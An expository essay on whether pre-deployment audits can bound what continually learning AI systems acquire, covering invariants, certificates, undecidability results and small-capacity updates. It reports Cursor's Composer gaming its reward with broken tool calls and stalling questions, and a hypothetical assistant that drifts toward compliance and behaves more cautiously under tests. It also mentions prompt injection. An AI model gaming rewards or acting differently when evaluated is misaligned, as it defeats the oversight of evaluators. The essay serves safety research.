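# Whether auditing a learning rule can bound what it will learn at deployment

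## What a learning rule is and what an audit of it can show

Machine-learning systems get most of their behaviour from data. During training, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the system performs well on examples. Developers have usually frozen these numbers before release, so regulators and safety institutes examine and report on the finished system, assuming that users will get the same one. A growing number of systems keep learning in use, which researchers call continual learning. An examiner can inspect such a system as it exists at release, but what it later knows and does will also depend on experience it has not yet had. The question is how much the examiner can still prove in advance.

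A little notation makes this exact. The *fixed parameters*, written θ, are the numbers that do not change during deployment. The *learned state*, s, is whatever does change with experience. The *learning rule* or update rule, U, is the fixed procedure that turns the current learned state and a new experience into the next learned state:

s(t+1) = U(θ, s(t), x(t))

The input x(t) is everything that arrives at step t, such as a user's message, a search result or a rating, and *experience* is the whole sequence of inputs. The system's behaviour at step t depends on θ, s(t) and x(t). An *audit* checks the system before deployment against a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. An auditor can do this by reading code and parameters, by testing behaviour or by proof.

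A running average is about the smallest system that fits the definition. It stores one number, m, and when it receives an input x, it moves m a tenth of the way towards x, to m + 0.1(x − m). The rate 0.1 is the fixed parameter and m is the learned state. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 10, and the specification is that m never exceeds 8. An auditor can read this program in a few seconds and understand completely how it learns, but can't tell from the program whether m will be 3 or 9 next month.

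In larger systems the fixed part can be tiny beside the learned part. *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) separates the variables that implement a learning algorithm from the variables that the algorithm changes, and describes a network in which about 2,400 variables of the first kind control about 257,200 of the second. Each weight of an ordinary network is replaced with a small recurrent unit, which carries a memory from step to step, and all the units share the same parameters. Someone who read every fixed number in that network would have read less than one per cent of the numbers that determine its output. With fixed numbers tuned on pictures of handwritten digits, the network could still learn to classify pictures of clothing, about which those numbers held no information.

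The proportion can also be reversed, with more parameters than activations. Kirsch and Schmidhuber point out that a plain recurrent network with N units has about N activations and about N² parameters. Their own network also blurs the usual distinction between the two, because the activations of its small units serve the function that weights serve in other networks. For an audit, it is safer to classify the numbers by whether they change in deployment than by their usual names.

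### Where the learning is stored

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three places where a system can learn. The first is its context, the text that a language model has in view during one session, which accumulates from turn to turn and disappears when the session ends. The second is an external store, such as a file of notes or a database, which the system writes to and reads from in later sessions while its weights stay the same. The third is its own parameters. A system can learn in all three places at once, and the paper calls a system "frozen" only if it learns in none of them. The paper's formal description matches the one above, in which an update mechanism changes an internal state and the output is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on that state and the input. The same question can therefore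 get different answers in different sessions, even from a model whose weights never change.

Learning in context happens in every chat application, and external stores are now common too. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes that the model took when a user gave it a strong cue. A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws on past conversations and curates the memory without explicit requests. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a more capable version in June 2026, designed for hundreds of millions of users and for memories that span years. The process also revises stored memories, for example by changing a planned trip to a past one. Anthropic opened a comparable Claude feature to free users in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026).

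Changing the weights after release remains mostly a research topic. Pacchiardi and colleagues list it as under research and describe the other two as already in wide use. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) is a recent example of research on changing weights. Among commercial products, the coding company Cursor's model Composer comes closest to an exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, and uses these to adjust all the weights. Cursor puts a new version into service as often as every five hours, after it passes a set of tests. Composer is thus still a frozen model while anyone is using it, but a new version may replace it later the same day.

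### How an evaluation expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay by Fazl Barez, describes an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. Over six months it learns exploitation techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. Many users who object to a refusal also turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so a rule that rewards user satisfaction gradually lowers CodeBot's threshold for complying. It might also learn to recognise the style of formal tests and behave more cautiously in them. All of this can happen without an attacker.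 The evaluators' report was accurate when written but no longer describes the model, which is why Barez says the evaluation "has a half-life". Constant retesting only partly solves the problem, because the model then learns from the tests too.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, but milder cases have occurred in real use with Composer. Cursor's engineers at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could not earn a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward. The engineers had written the learning rule and could read every line of it, but both habits still surprised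 them.

Barez confines the problem to changes in the weights, arguing that an operator can delete a harmful document that a memory feature retrieves, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights. Deletion may be harder once a background process has blended hundreds of conversations into one summary. The difference matters for repair, but much less for whether the evaluation still holds, because behaviour depends on s wherever s is stored. Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Barez, later adopted the wider definition. The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* extends the concern to alignment, which aims to make systems pursue what their developers intend, because many alignment techniques also assume a single static base model.

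The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists remedies that include logs of every update, a separation between stable parts that carry the safety behaviour and plastic parts that learn, and "drift bounds", which would trigger a new evaluation when a model has moved too far from the version that evaluators tested. In the running average example, if the auditor approves the system at m = 5 and the program stops learning before m has moved by more than 3, m cannot pass 8. For a neural network, the auditor also needs to know a limit on how much behaviour can change for a given movement of the weights, because without that limit a small drift may do great harm. Barez concedes that none of these remedies is fully developed, and in January 2026 he thought continual learning at scale was still fairly distant for the leading models.

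### The argument against auditing the rule, and its gap

The case for pessimism can be set out in four steps.

1. What the system does depends on its learned state as well as on its fixed parameters.
2. The learned state depends on experience that lies in the future at the time of the audit.
3. Nobody can enumerate that experience. A mere 100 yes-or-no events have 2^100 possible histories, about 1.3 × 10^30, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need some 40 trillion years.
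4. Therefore, checking θ case by case does not verify what the system will acquire.

The argument is sound as stated, and it also applies to frozen networks, since for some of them a suitable prompt can in theory bring out almost any function. But step 4 depends on the words "case by case". A proof can cover all histories without listing them, so the argument does not show that an examination before release can establish nothing about the learned result, as people tend to conclude when they drop those words.

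An *invariant* of a learning rule is a property that every step of the rule preserves, so if it holds at the start, it holds after any experience of any length. Programmers have used invariants for decades to reason about loops. Suppose a counter starts at 0, adds 2 for every yes and subtracts 4 for every no. After 100 events it has been through one of 2^100 histories, and in every one of them it holds an even number, because zero is even and adding 2 to an even number or subtracting 4 from it leaves an even number. We know from this proof that the counter can't hold an odd number, but not whether it will read 38 or −214. We can hope that auditing a learning rule will give us the same kind of knowledge, which limits the possible outcomes without predicting the actual one.

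The obstacle to a general audit is undecidability, not the number of possible histories. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) studies neural controllers that learn to carry out exact procedures on a grid of unlimited size, and do so correctly on inputs thousands of digits long. The paper proves that no algorithm can determine, for every pair of such controllers, how long the test inputs must be before success on them guarantees success on all longer ones. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program ever stops and which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable in general. The same difficulty can arise for a learner with unlimited memory that takes in its experience item by item: no general method can decide, for arbitrary learning rules, whether some experience leads to a forbidden state. It may still be possible to prove this for a particular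 rule. The paper's approach is to extract a small discrete controller from the network and reason about its specific structure, much as the two-line proof used the fact that both steps of the counter are even.

### What has to be proved, and three ways to make it provable

Let H be the set of experiences that the auditor allows for, and for each experience h in H let s_h be the learned state that the system has after going through h. The target is then:

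for every h in H, s_h meets the specification.

H should contain the beginnings of experiences as well as complete ones, since the system acts before an experience is complete. It must also account for the system's influence on its own experience, because users react to what it does and an agent chooses many of its inputs. The states s_h form the *reachable set*, which contains every learned state that some permitted experience could produce. The target holds exactly when every state in that set is acceptable.

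It is easy to say which states are acceptable for the running average, because the specification concerns m itself. For a language model, the specification usually concerns behaviour, for example that the model never helps anyone build a weapon. Somebody then has to work out which states of a vast memory would lead the model to give such help on some input, and a proof about s is only as useful as this link between state and behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the raw state too unwieldy to evaluate, so they replace it with a profile of capabilities and tendencies, which they propose to track along sampled trajectories. They add that no such profile fully predicts what a model will do.

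Five things determine the reachable set: the starting state, the fixed parameters, the learning rule, the permitted experiences, and the states the memory can hold. The auditor can read the starting state and the parameters directly. One can tighten the other three by constraining the learning rule U, shrinking the set of permitted experiences H, or reducing the number of possible states.

The unmodified running average replaces m with 0.9m + 0.1x. This is a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 10, so m stays in that range whatever the inputs. This invariant is too weak to prove the specification, and a better proof would not help, because the system can violate the specification. If m starts at 0 and every input is 10, m reaches 7.94 after 15 steps and 8.15 after 16.

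Suppose we constrain the rule by having the program compute each new value and then cut it off at 8. Then m never exceeds 8 after any update, and the proof needs no assumption about the inputs, not even that they stay below 10. But the cutoff also prevents the system from learning certain truths. If the inputs average 9, it will wrongly settle at 8.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also recommend a different constraint, favouring contractive rules, under which two copies of a system that start in different states and receive the same inputs move closer together. The running average is already contractive, since the gap between two copies shrinks by a tenth at each step and falls below one per cent of its original size after 44 steps. Contraction makes the state easier to predict for someone who knows the inputs, but it does not keep m below 8, because the inputs can push it higher.

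**Restricting the experience.** An auditor can also leave the rule unchanged and assume that no input exceeds 8 and that m starts no higher than 8. Each new value of m is then at most 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 8 = 8, so the specification always holds. This proof is as rigorous as the one for clipping, but the program does not enforce its assumption about inputs. If m is 8, a single input of 10 raises it to 8.2. A filter that discards every input above 8 would enforce the assumption, but the filter would then be part of the learning rule, and the auditor should examine it as such.

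A softer restriction uses the *deployment distribution*, the probabilities with which different experiences occur in use. If the inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 10, m settles around 5 with a standard deviation of about 0.66, and a value above 8 is rare at any given moment. But such a value will eventually occur in an endless deployment. A claim of this kind therefore needs a time limit as well as a probability, and it also fails if the users change.

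The algebra in these proofs is trivial, but nobody can do it by hand for a neural network. Engineers instead look for a *certificate*, a computed proof that a specification holds for every member of a stated set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a survey of methods from control theory, describes one way to prove safety for infinitely many states with finitely many checks. The engineer tests a safety condition at sampled points and also enforces a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the tested function can change between points. If the condition holds at one point, it then also holds in a small ball around that point, and enough balls cover the region.

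The running average gives a small example. Suppose the inputs are at most 7. From m = 8, the highest possible next value is 7.9, which is 0.1 below the limit of 8. The next value changes by only 0.9 for each unit of m, so this one check covers every m within 0.11 of 8. Lower values of m leave more room, so 41 checks spaced 0.2 apart are enough to show that none of the infinitely many values between 0 and 8 can be followed by a value above 8. The checks don't cover a system that starts outside that range, such as at 9.

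**Limiting the states.** The *capacity* of a learner is the number of bits that its learned state can hold. If m is stored in 8 bits, as one of 256 evenly spaced values from 0 to 10, an auditor can test every state the system could ever be in. Of these, 205 meet the specification and 51 violate it, but the tests do not show which states the system will reach. If the same 8 bits covered only the range from 0 to 8, all 256 states would pass and the audit would be complete, whatever the learning rule or the experience. A small capacity alone is no protection, since a single bit is enough to switch between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

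To learn more, the auditor has to use the rule itself. If the inputs also take 256 values, there are 65,536 combinations of state and input, and a computer can begin at the starting state and try every input from each state it reaches until it finds no new states. Suppose the program rounds each new value down and m starts at 0. The memory then never gets past its 247th value, about 9.65, because even an input of 10 adds too little there to reach the next one. It can therefore reach only 42 of the 51 bad states. The search is exact and covers experiences of every length without listing them.

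However, the work it requires grows with the number of states, and each added bit doubles that number. A memory of 100 bits has 2^100 possible states, the same as the number of histories in the pessimist's example. One page of stored notes, at 2,000 characters of 8 bits each, has 2^16,000 possible states.

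## Networks that learn with their weights frozen

A recurrent network can keep learning after its weights are frozen, because its activations can record what it has met so far. In 1990, Cotter and Conwell described fixed-weight networks that learn, and Younger and colleagues returned to the idea in 1999. In 2001, Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a long series of related tasks, giving it at every step the correct answer for the previous step. After enough training, such a network could get better at a new task while its weights stayed constant. In the notation used above, θ contains the network's weights, s contains its activations, and the learning rule U is its ordinary computation.

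Those networks learned from correct answers. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) extended the method to learning from rewards and called it deep meta-reinforcement learning. Their simplest test was a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers that pay out with unknown probabilities. Each episode consisted of 100 pulls on a new machine, with both probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. Before each pull, a recurrent network with 48 memory units received its last choice, the resulting reward and the number of the pull, and then chose a lever. Over 20,000 episodes, a standard training algorithm adjusted the weights to raise the total reward. The researchers reset the activations before each episode, so only the weights could carry anything from one machine to the next. They then set the learning rate to zero and ran 300 new episodes.

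On such machines, a player who guesses wins 50 times in 100 pulls on average, and one who knows the better lever from the start wins about 67 times. The frozen network came closer to 67 wins than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but not as close as Gittins indices, the optimal method for this problem. Without the reward among its inputs, it did no better than chance. This rules out a fixed strategy that happened to work, so the network was learning from its rewards. Because its weights were frozen, it could store what it learned only in its activations.

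The rule that the network follows can differ greatly from the algorithm that trained it. Another experiment gave a network eleven levers and only five pulls. One lever paid 5, nine paid 1, and the eleventh paid at most 1, but the amount revealed which lever paid 5. Without being programmed to do so, the trained network pulled the eleventh lever once and then the best one four times, which earns 20.55 on average. Trying the ordinary levers one by one would earn 11. An auditor who had read the training code that produced U would still have to work out U from some ten thousand weights. The rule is also fitted to the training tasks. Networks trained on pairs of levers whose payout probabilities added up to 1 did worse on independent levers than networks trained on independent levers.

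In these experiments the networks kept receiving rewards. *Dynamical learning of dynamics* (Klos, Kalle Kossio and colleagues, 2019) showed that a frozen network can retain what it has learned after the teaching stops. Networks were first trained on waves with periods of 10, 15 and 20. Their weights were then all fixed, and they were given a wave with a new period, together with a running signal of their error. The networks soon imitated the new wave. Holding one of each network's own outputs constant at its recent average was enough to keep the network producing that wave after the error signal stopped.

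Some networks are hybrids, in which fixed weights control changes to other weights. In *AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026), a small fixed network computes a signal m after each trial, and every changeable weight p then becomes λp + ηmab, where a and b are the activities of the two units it connects and λ and η are constants. The activities never exceed 1 in size and m has a maximum size M, so if λ is below 1, an auditor can prove that a weight that starts at zero will never exceed ηM/(1 − λ) in size. With λ = 0.9 and ηM = 0.1, the limit is 1. But one of the tasks is to infer the ranking of eight items from comparisons between neighbours, and the limit does not show whether a network has learned the ranking correctly or backwards, because it holds in both cases.

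### A prompt as a program

Wang's network learns which lever to pull and little else. Language models take in far more varied experience, because a prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, can contain anything. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which produces text one symbol at a time and uses a mechanism called attention to draw on all earlier symbols. In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, they proved that a single transformer of finite size, with its weights frozen, can compute every computable function, meaning everything that some computer program could work out with unlimited time and memory. Each function requires only a finite prompt, which works for inputs of any length.

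The proof constructs the transformer as an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, in this case programs for a simple computer called the two-tape Post–Turing machine. Its tapes, A and B, are endless rows of cells that contain 0 or 1, and a head points at one cell of each. An instruction can move a head one cell left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the cell under a head has a given value, or halt. The prompt lists the instructions in order. Because jumps can be of any length but the alphabet has only 23 symbols, the prompt gives each jump's distance as a row of plus or minus signs.

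The transformer runs the program by writing down each step as it takes it. It has no tape, so it reconstructs one from this record. Attention finds a head's position by adding up the moves to the right and subtracting those to the left, then finds the last value written there. If nothing was written there, the cell contains 0. A similar count of steps and jumps shows which instruction comes next. The record is therefore the computation's entire memory. Even the input is given as a record of steps that would have written it on tape A.

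Consider a program with three instructions:

- Instruction 0: if the cell under head A contains 1, jump to instruction 2.
- Instruction 1: write 1 in the cell under head A.
- Instruction 2: halt.

The prompt for this program has eight symbols: an opening mark, four symbols for the jump (its type, two plus signs and an end mark), one for the write, one for the halt and a closing mark. On the tape, 10 stands for a data bit 0 and 11 for a data bit 1, so that 00 can mean blank.

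| Input | Tape A at the start | Steps that the transformer writes | Tape A at the end | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 00 | no jump; write 1; halt | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | jump forward two; halt | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | jump forward two; halt | 11 | 1 |

The program returns any input unchanged, or 0 if the input is empty. If the sixth symbol of the prompt were "write 0", the program would return nothing for an empty input, so the same weights would compute a different function. Longer programs work in the same way. The method is reasonably efficient, since a task that takes an ordinary Turing machine t steps takes the transformer on the order of t log t written steps.

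Learning algorithms are computable functions too, so one prompt makes this transformer keep a running average of the numbers that follow, and another makes it fit a neural network to them. Its fixed weights contain only the rule "find the next instruction and carry it out", so its input supplies the learning rule as well as the data. An auditor who verified every weight would know that the transformer carries out instructions correctly, but not which instructions it will receive.

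### Random weights

Such flexibility may not be rare. Qiu and colleagues designed their weights by hand, but two papers from 2026 found related kinds of flexibility in networks with random weights.

Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, freeze everything except the embedding, the table that turns each input symbol into a vector. They prove that one frozen transformer can simulate every transformer with the same number of layers and of attention heads, the units in each layer that read earlier symbols in parallel. The embedding encodes the simulated transformer's weights. Random frozen weights work with probability 1 if the vectors are long enough. The required length grows with the number of routes through the heads, which is H^L for H heads in each of L layers. Vectors of about a thousand numbers were enough for 2 heads and 3 layers in their experiments, but 12 heads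 and 12 layers give about 9 trillion routes.

Training can find useful embeddings, though less reliably than the theorem might suggest. With random frozen weights and trained input and output tables, the network was 94.4 per cent accurate at judging whether parentheses balance. On a task that required following two references back through a text, it was only 30.5 per cent accurate, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Adding two standard components, residual connections and layer normalisation, raised this to 85.7 per cent, although the proof cannot accommodate layer normalisation. The main limitation for an audit is that the embedding is normally one of the fixed parameters, so the result matters only for systems that can alter their embedding in use.

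Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, vary the prompt instead. They use a soft prompt, a series of vectors placed directly in front of the embedded input, which need not correspond to any words. The network has a single attention layer with random, untrained weights. Suppose we know the values y_i of a function at n points x_i and want to estimate it at a new point x. A classical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, takes an average in which nearby points count most:

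estimate(x) = Σ exp(−|x − x_i|² / 2h²) y_i / Σ exp(−|x − x_i|² / 2h²)

The number h sets how quickly the influence of a point fades with distance. Attention also computes an average with exponential weights. It gives each prompt vector a score and a value, and returns Σ exp(score_i) value_i / Σ exp(score_i), plus a small contribution from the input itself. Once a common factor cancels, the exponent in the estimator is linear in x, and so is an attention score. Each prompt vector therefore only needs a score that matches the exponent and a value equal to y_i. These conditions are linear equations, and there are two more of them than x has coordinates. In Hsu and Lai's experiments there were 5 equations for 256 unknowns, and random weights make them solvable with probability 1. Adding the same large constant to every prompt vector's score makes the input's own contribution negligible.

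The method can approximate any Hölder function, one for which |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|^α for some constant L and some α between 0 and 1. This condition excludes sudden jumps. For the smoothest functions in this class (α = 1) on the surface of a sphere, the average squared error falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of prompt vectors, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many vectors. In the experiments, the prompted network was almost indistinguishable from the classical estimator.

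The network's weights were generated at random before anyone had chosen a function, so inspecting them could not reveal what the network would compute. An auditor can still prove that, for every soft prompt, the output stays within the range of the values that the vectors contribute, because it is a weighted average of those values. If the operator rejects all vectors above a certain length, the auditor can calculate a limit on the output from the network's weights alone.

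### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a general limit on checking programs. His theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, rather than its code. Such a property is non-trivial if some computable functions have it and others don't. For any non-trivial property, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program's function has that property.

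The theorem also applies to the prompts of a universal transformer with unlimited steps. Suppose the specification forbids the transformer from outputting a certain string X, and a checker can decide for any prompt whether this will ever happen. Qiu's construction mechanically translates any program M into a prompt that makes the transformer run M and output X if M stops. The prompt violates the specification exactly if M stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is unsolvable. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues for a similar conclusion using a model built to misbehave if its verifier approves it and behave well otherwise.

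*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that Rice's theorem does not rule out an answer for a particular function. For example, a few lines of reasoning settle what the eight-symbol prompt above does for every input. An operator could also accept only prompts that come with a proof of good behaviour, but would then refuse many harmless ones.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the theorem to systems that modify themselves. No algorithm can determine, for every system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. This conclusion is too strong, because the running average with a cutoff at 8 keeps changing with its inputs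 indefinitely, yet provably never exceeds 8. The cutoff does sacrifice generality, as Gumbau Mezquita would point out, but a system with such a limit can still learn.

### How far the theorems reach

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, tested whether the result extends from hand-built weights to a commercial model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. They translated a small universal Turing machine, which can run any program supplied to it as data, into 2,027 rules for replacing symbols. With randomness switched off and a single system prompt, the model applied every rule correctly. Because the list of rules is finite, checking each one covers computations of every length.

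An earlier paper by Schuurmans, *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), showed that another Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, is computationally universal when given an external memory, but it relied on ordinary software to help interpret the model's output. The later result requires less outside help, but it still depends on a procedure that chat products do not use, which moves along a string of unlimited length, shows the model a short piece at a time and adds each reply to the far end.

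A real model also has a limited context window, so it can be in only finitely many states. Rice's theorem no longer applies, because a computer could in principle run every prompt until the model stops or repeats an earlier state. The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation, which depends on how many bits the context can hold. Gumbau Mezquita classifies the problem for a fixed finite system as decidable but PSPACE-hard, which means no method is likely to be efficient in the worst case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a similar result by Agarwal for networks that process their input in a single pass, and adds that some restricted systems and properties may still be easy to verify.

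Finite precision weakens the theorem further. Qiu and colleagues assume exact arithmetic because their transformer has to distinguish attention scores that are very close together. For a text of I symbols, their proof guarantees gaps between scores on the order of 1/I⁵. Leaving constants aside, the gap at 25 symbols is one part in ten million, about the finest difference that ordinary 32-bit numbers can represent near 1. The transformer might still work on longer texts, but the proof no longer guarantees it. The number of bits needed grows only with the logarithm of the length, so more precise arithmetic would help, at least up to some greater length.

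Someone typing into a chat window can choose only from a fixed vocabulary, whose tokens correspond to a tiny fraction of the soft-prompt vectors that Hsu and Lai's construction may require. Their result applies more directly to a system that stores its memories as vectors, or to an attacker with access to the model's internals.

These proofs all show that suitable prompts exist, but not how often they would occur in normal use. Results from Wang's networks suggest that training makes some kinds of learning much more likely than others. This is less reassuring if the specification must hold for every permitted experience, because a single harmful prompt that is permitted would violate it, and someone may write that prompt on purpose.

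### What an interpreter can guarantee

An auditor who cannot check every program can still check the interpreter that runs them all. Qiu's machine has only a few instructions, which move a head, write a bit, jump or halt. Whatever the prompt, a head can therefore be at most t cells from its starting point after t steps, and no program can delete a file, because no instruction does that. An auditor can prove both limits by checking each instruction, without examining any prompts. This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because a property shared by every program the interpreter can run is trivial in Rice's sense. Wang's network has a similar guarantee, because its output layer lets it choose only between the levers, whatever rewards it has received.

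For an agent based on a language model, the interpreter is the software around the model. The model writes a request to call a function, such as one that reads a calendar, and the software carries it out only if the function is on a list of permitted functions. If the operator has not supplied a function that deletes files, nothing in the agent's context or memory can make it call one. An auditor can verify this by examining a modest amount of ordinary code, without looking at the model's weights. The guarantee requires that the code have no relevant errors and that each function do only what its description says. Coding agents often need a function that runs arbitrary commands on a computer, which removes most of the guarantee because one of those commands can delete files.

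An interpreter can also control some outputs. For example, it can withhold any message that contains the string X. No general procedure can predict which prompts would lead a universal transformer to produce X, but the interpreter can still block every message that contains it by checking each one before release.

This works because X is an exact string. A filter meant to stop the model from passing on a dangerous recipe must also recognise the recipe when it is paraphrased, translated, written as code or split across ten harmless-looking messages. What an agent has learned is harder still to control. Software can check a function call's name and arguments against a list before the call runs, but it has no equivalent step at which to check an agent's conclusion that a customer is dishonest. That conclusion may be spread over several notes or thousands of activations, and it may appear only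 in how the agent uses permitted functions, for instance when it sends a false accusation to an approved address.

Even a single action often can't be judged harmful or harmless from the call alone. The interpreter receives the same request to pay 500 dollars into a certain account whether it came from the agent's owner or from a forged invoice. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* reports a finding by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Classifiers meant to detect such attacks did little better than chance when the attack manipulated the context. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that fixed policies either let these attacks through or block legitimate requests.

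## Limiting how much a learner can store: updates of thirteen parameters

Some frozen networks can carry out any computation given a long enough prompt, so a natural precaution is to keep the learned state small. A state of B bits can take at most 2^B values, and because the other parameters are frozen, each value corresponds to one fixed system. Experience of any length can only select one of these systems. This bound holds for any learning rule, including one the auditor has never seen.

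An auditor could test every state of the 8-bit running average, and can do the same with 20 bits, which allow 1,048,576 systems. If each test takes a minute, a hundred machines can finish in just over a week. The tests cover only the questions they include, but that is also true of tests on a frozen model.

Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each hold 208 bits, which allow about 4 × 10^62 different systems, too many to test. A context of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds about 16,600 bits, because each token holds log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. These capacities add, so a product that learns in both its parameters and its context has a learned state of about 16,800 bits.

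### Learning to reason with 26 bytes

Thirteen parameters may seem too few to learn anything worth auditing. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, showed otherwise with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, normally changes all of them. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each weight matrix W frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices. The dimension that these two matrices share is the rank, and a lower rank means fewer numbers to train. Even at rank 1, however, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in a model of 8 billion. The new method, TinyLoRA, replaces W with

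W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

When an input reaches this layer, Vᵀ extracts its components along the few directions to which W responds most strongly (two in the main experiments). The matrix in brackets mixes these components, Σ rescales them, and U turns the result into a correction to the layer's output. U, Σ and V come from a standard factorisation of W, the singular value decomposition, and the P's are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u. Many layers can share these numbers, so a whole model can have as few as one trainable parameter. For an audit, the v's are the learned state s, and everything else in the formula belongs to the fixed parameters θ.

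In one experiment, the model was trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 mathematical word problems. It attempted each problem four times in each of three passes and was rewarded for correct final answers. Training 13 parameters, which occupy 26 bytes, raised accuracy on separate problems from 76 to 91 per cent, and training 120 raised it to 95 per cent. Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, reached only 83 per cent with 13 parameters and 84 per cent with 120.

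Another experiment in the same paper found a smaller gain on GSM8K. It used a different prompt format and 8,523 harder practice problems, and it took its baseline from earlier work. The model scored 88.2 per cent before training and 91.8 per cent with 13 trained parameters. A large part of the 15-point gain in the first experiment may therefore reflect a low starting point. The update still helped on harder material. Over six sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy was 40.3 per cent before training, 50.1 per cent with 13 trained parameters and 55.2 per cent after training all 7.6 billion. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two thirds of the gain from training all of them.

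Training even a single parameter improved accuracy on GSM8K by about four points. If that parameter has 16 bits, it allows at most 65,536 different models, and an auditor could test every one of them before release. Such an exhaustive audit is rarely practical for a language model that can learn something useful.

### Why so few bits are enough

Morris and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning needs less capacity than supervised training because its signal contains less irrelevant information. Supervised training on a worked solution pushes the model to reproduce the incidental wording as well as the useful steps. A reward for a correct answer carries at most one bit per attempt, and that bit depends only on whether the attempt succeeded.

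The update's 26 bytes almost certainly don't contain enough mathematics to solve thousands of problems. More probably, the model already had the ability, and the update makes it use that ability more often. Similarly, a ten-character shelf mark is enough to find a 500-page book because the book is already in the library. Morris and colleagues suggest that their update mainly changes the model's style, for instance by making it write longer solutions, which tends to improve accuracy in mathematics.

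*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for this kind of selection in larger updates. The researchers compared four pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. At every token of the base model's solutions, they checked what the trained version would have written next. The two disagreed at about 1 to 4 per cent of positions, and the trained version's choice was almost always among the base model's five most likely tokens. When the researchers inserted the trained version's choices at only those positions, the base model matched the trained version's accuracy exactly. Random substitutions brought no improvement. A survey, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), also cites evidence that LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning at very low ranks.

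How much a small update can do depends on what the model already contains. Meta's Llama 3 models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama for the same performance. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have met similar problems in its original training. They found that larger Qwen models needed smaller updates to come within 5 per cent of what full fine-tuning achieves, and they expect that a handful of parameters may be enough to train models with trillions of parameters for many tasks.

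This counts against trying to limit a learner's behaviour by limiting its capacity. A 208-bit cap on the update allows the same number of possible systems whether the model is small or large, but the systems made from a large model can draw on many more abilities, some of which may be dangerous.

### What a small capacity does limit

An update of 208 bits can point to information the system already contains, but it can store at most 208 bits about what the system has experienced. A random sixteen-digit number takes about 53 bits, so the update could record three such numbers but not four.

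An earlier paper with the same first author, *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), makes this precise. It measures memorisation by compression, so a model has memorised a text to the extent that having the model shortens the text's shortest description. The measure excludes whatever general knowledge would explain, since a model that can do arithmetic may give the value of 2^100 without having stored it. The paper proves that the total memorised about a set of independent texts cannot exceed the information in the trained model. An auditor can therefore guarantee before release that a 208-bit learner will never memorise a customer database, whoever its users are. The guarantee covers only new information, so if the fixed parameters already contain a confidential text, a few learned bits may be enough to make the model recite it.

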